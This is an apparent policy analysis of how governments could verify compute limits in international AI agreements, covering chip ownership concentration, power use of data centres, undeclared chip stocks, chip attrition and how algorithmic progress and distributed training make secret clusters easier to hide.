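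Power use is harder to interpret. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts for about 1.74 million H100e is about 1.1 kilowatts each, so a 5-megawatt site could hold about 4,600 H100e. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2024 estimate that over 80% of data-centre power went to work other than AI. That share has probably fallen since, but an ordinary data centre could still house a cluster of a few thousand chips without its power use looking unusual. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose both their power use and their GPU imports, which together would be much more informative than either alone.

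The most thorough approach is to gather chips at sites where inspectors can watch them continuously, as Plan A proposes. The largest data centres could become declared sites, so only scattered chips would have to move. Those chips would need buildings with enough power and cooling, and would be out of use during the move.

### Five owners, and everyone else

Much of this is feasible because ownership is concentrated. Five American cloud companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from an Epoch AI estimate of 63% in early 2024. Washington could cover most of the world's stock without a treaty or new hardware by ordering these companies to register their chips and report large customers.

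The difficulty is the other 29%, or 5.8 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. China had about 2 million of these and SpaceXAI about 0.6 million, which leaves roughly 3.2 million with smaller cloud companies, governments, universities and others.

Few developers publish the size of their training runs, but Llama 3's used 16,384 H100s. The 5.8 million H100e outside the five companies could support about 350 runs of that size at once. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* implies that frontier models in 2025 needed hardware equal to roughly 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Even at the top of that range, those 5.8 million H100e would be enough for 58 clusters.

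Those chips have many owners, and bringing 100,000 of them together would be expensive and hard to hide. But even a register that covered 99% of a stock of 44 million H100e would miss 440,000, which is 27 times what Meta used for Llama 3.

Concentration is therefore good evidence that governments could cap or monitor the largest developers, but not that they could prevent a secret project. Rising concentration doesn't solve this problem, because the total stock of chips grew so fast that everyone else's holdings more than doubled in less than two years, even as the five companies' share rose by eight percentage points.

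### Whether undeclared chips would become harmless with time

Some undeclared stock already exists, including the roughly 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips. In addition, Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

After a production halt, nobody could add new chips to a hidden stock, so it would shrink as its existing chips failed. To see how quickly, suppose one secret project somehow controlled 660,000 H100e.

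| Yearly attrition | Until 100,000 H100e are left | Until 16,384 are left |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 30 years | 60 years |
| 10% | 18 years | 35 years |
| 20% | 8 years | 17 years |

The 20% row allows for a project that can't get parts or repairs. The longest times would be far too long if chips wore out at around the same age. But a government worried about a secret project in the next few years could not count on chip failures to stop it.

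Meanwhile, better algorithms would reduce the number of chips the project needed. If training efficiency improves by a factor a each year, attrition cancels the gain only when:

yearly attrition = 1 − 1/a

If progress continued at the familiar rate of threefold a year, two-thirds of the hidden chips would have to fail every year to keep the project from advancing. Progress would probably be slower in a halt. But even at the lowest of the earlier estimates for a fixed stock, a 6.5-fold gain over five years, 31% of the chips would have to fail each year, which is well above any credible estimate of chip failures.

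The same progress makes a secret cluster easier to hide. At OpenAI's average power use per H100e, a cluster of 16,384 H100e needs about 18 megawatts. After three years of threefold annual progress, about 600 H100e could train an equally good model in the same time, using less than 1 megawatt. In the slower case, it would take about 3,800 H100e and just over 4 megawatts, which is also below the 5-megawatt line.

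This assumes that the secret project can get the new methods. If the leading developers stopped publishing, it would have to steal them or find its own. It might find some, since many past innovations needed little hardware. Legal developers would use the same methods on far more chips, so the project would not necessarily catch up with them. That is some reassurance if the worry is that a rival will take the lead, but not if a model of a certain ability is dangerous whoever has it.

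Training spread over many places would weaken all of these tools. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation* gives DiLoCo, a distributed training method, as an example of research that could undermine limits on large clusters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers an extreme case in which developers train on thousands of consumer devices, which controls on AI chips would not cover.

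A government could respond by lowering the number of chips an owner may hold without registering. A limit of 100,000 H100e would have to fall to 1,000 in a little over four years to keep pace with threefold yearly progress. By then a register that began with a few dozen companies would have to include universities and many small businesses, and inspectors would be looking for clusters small enough to fit in a single room.
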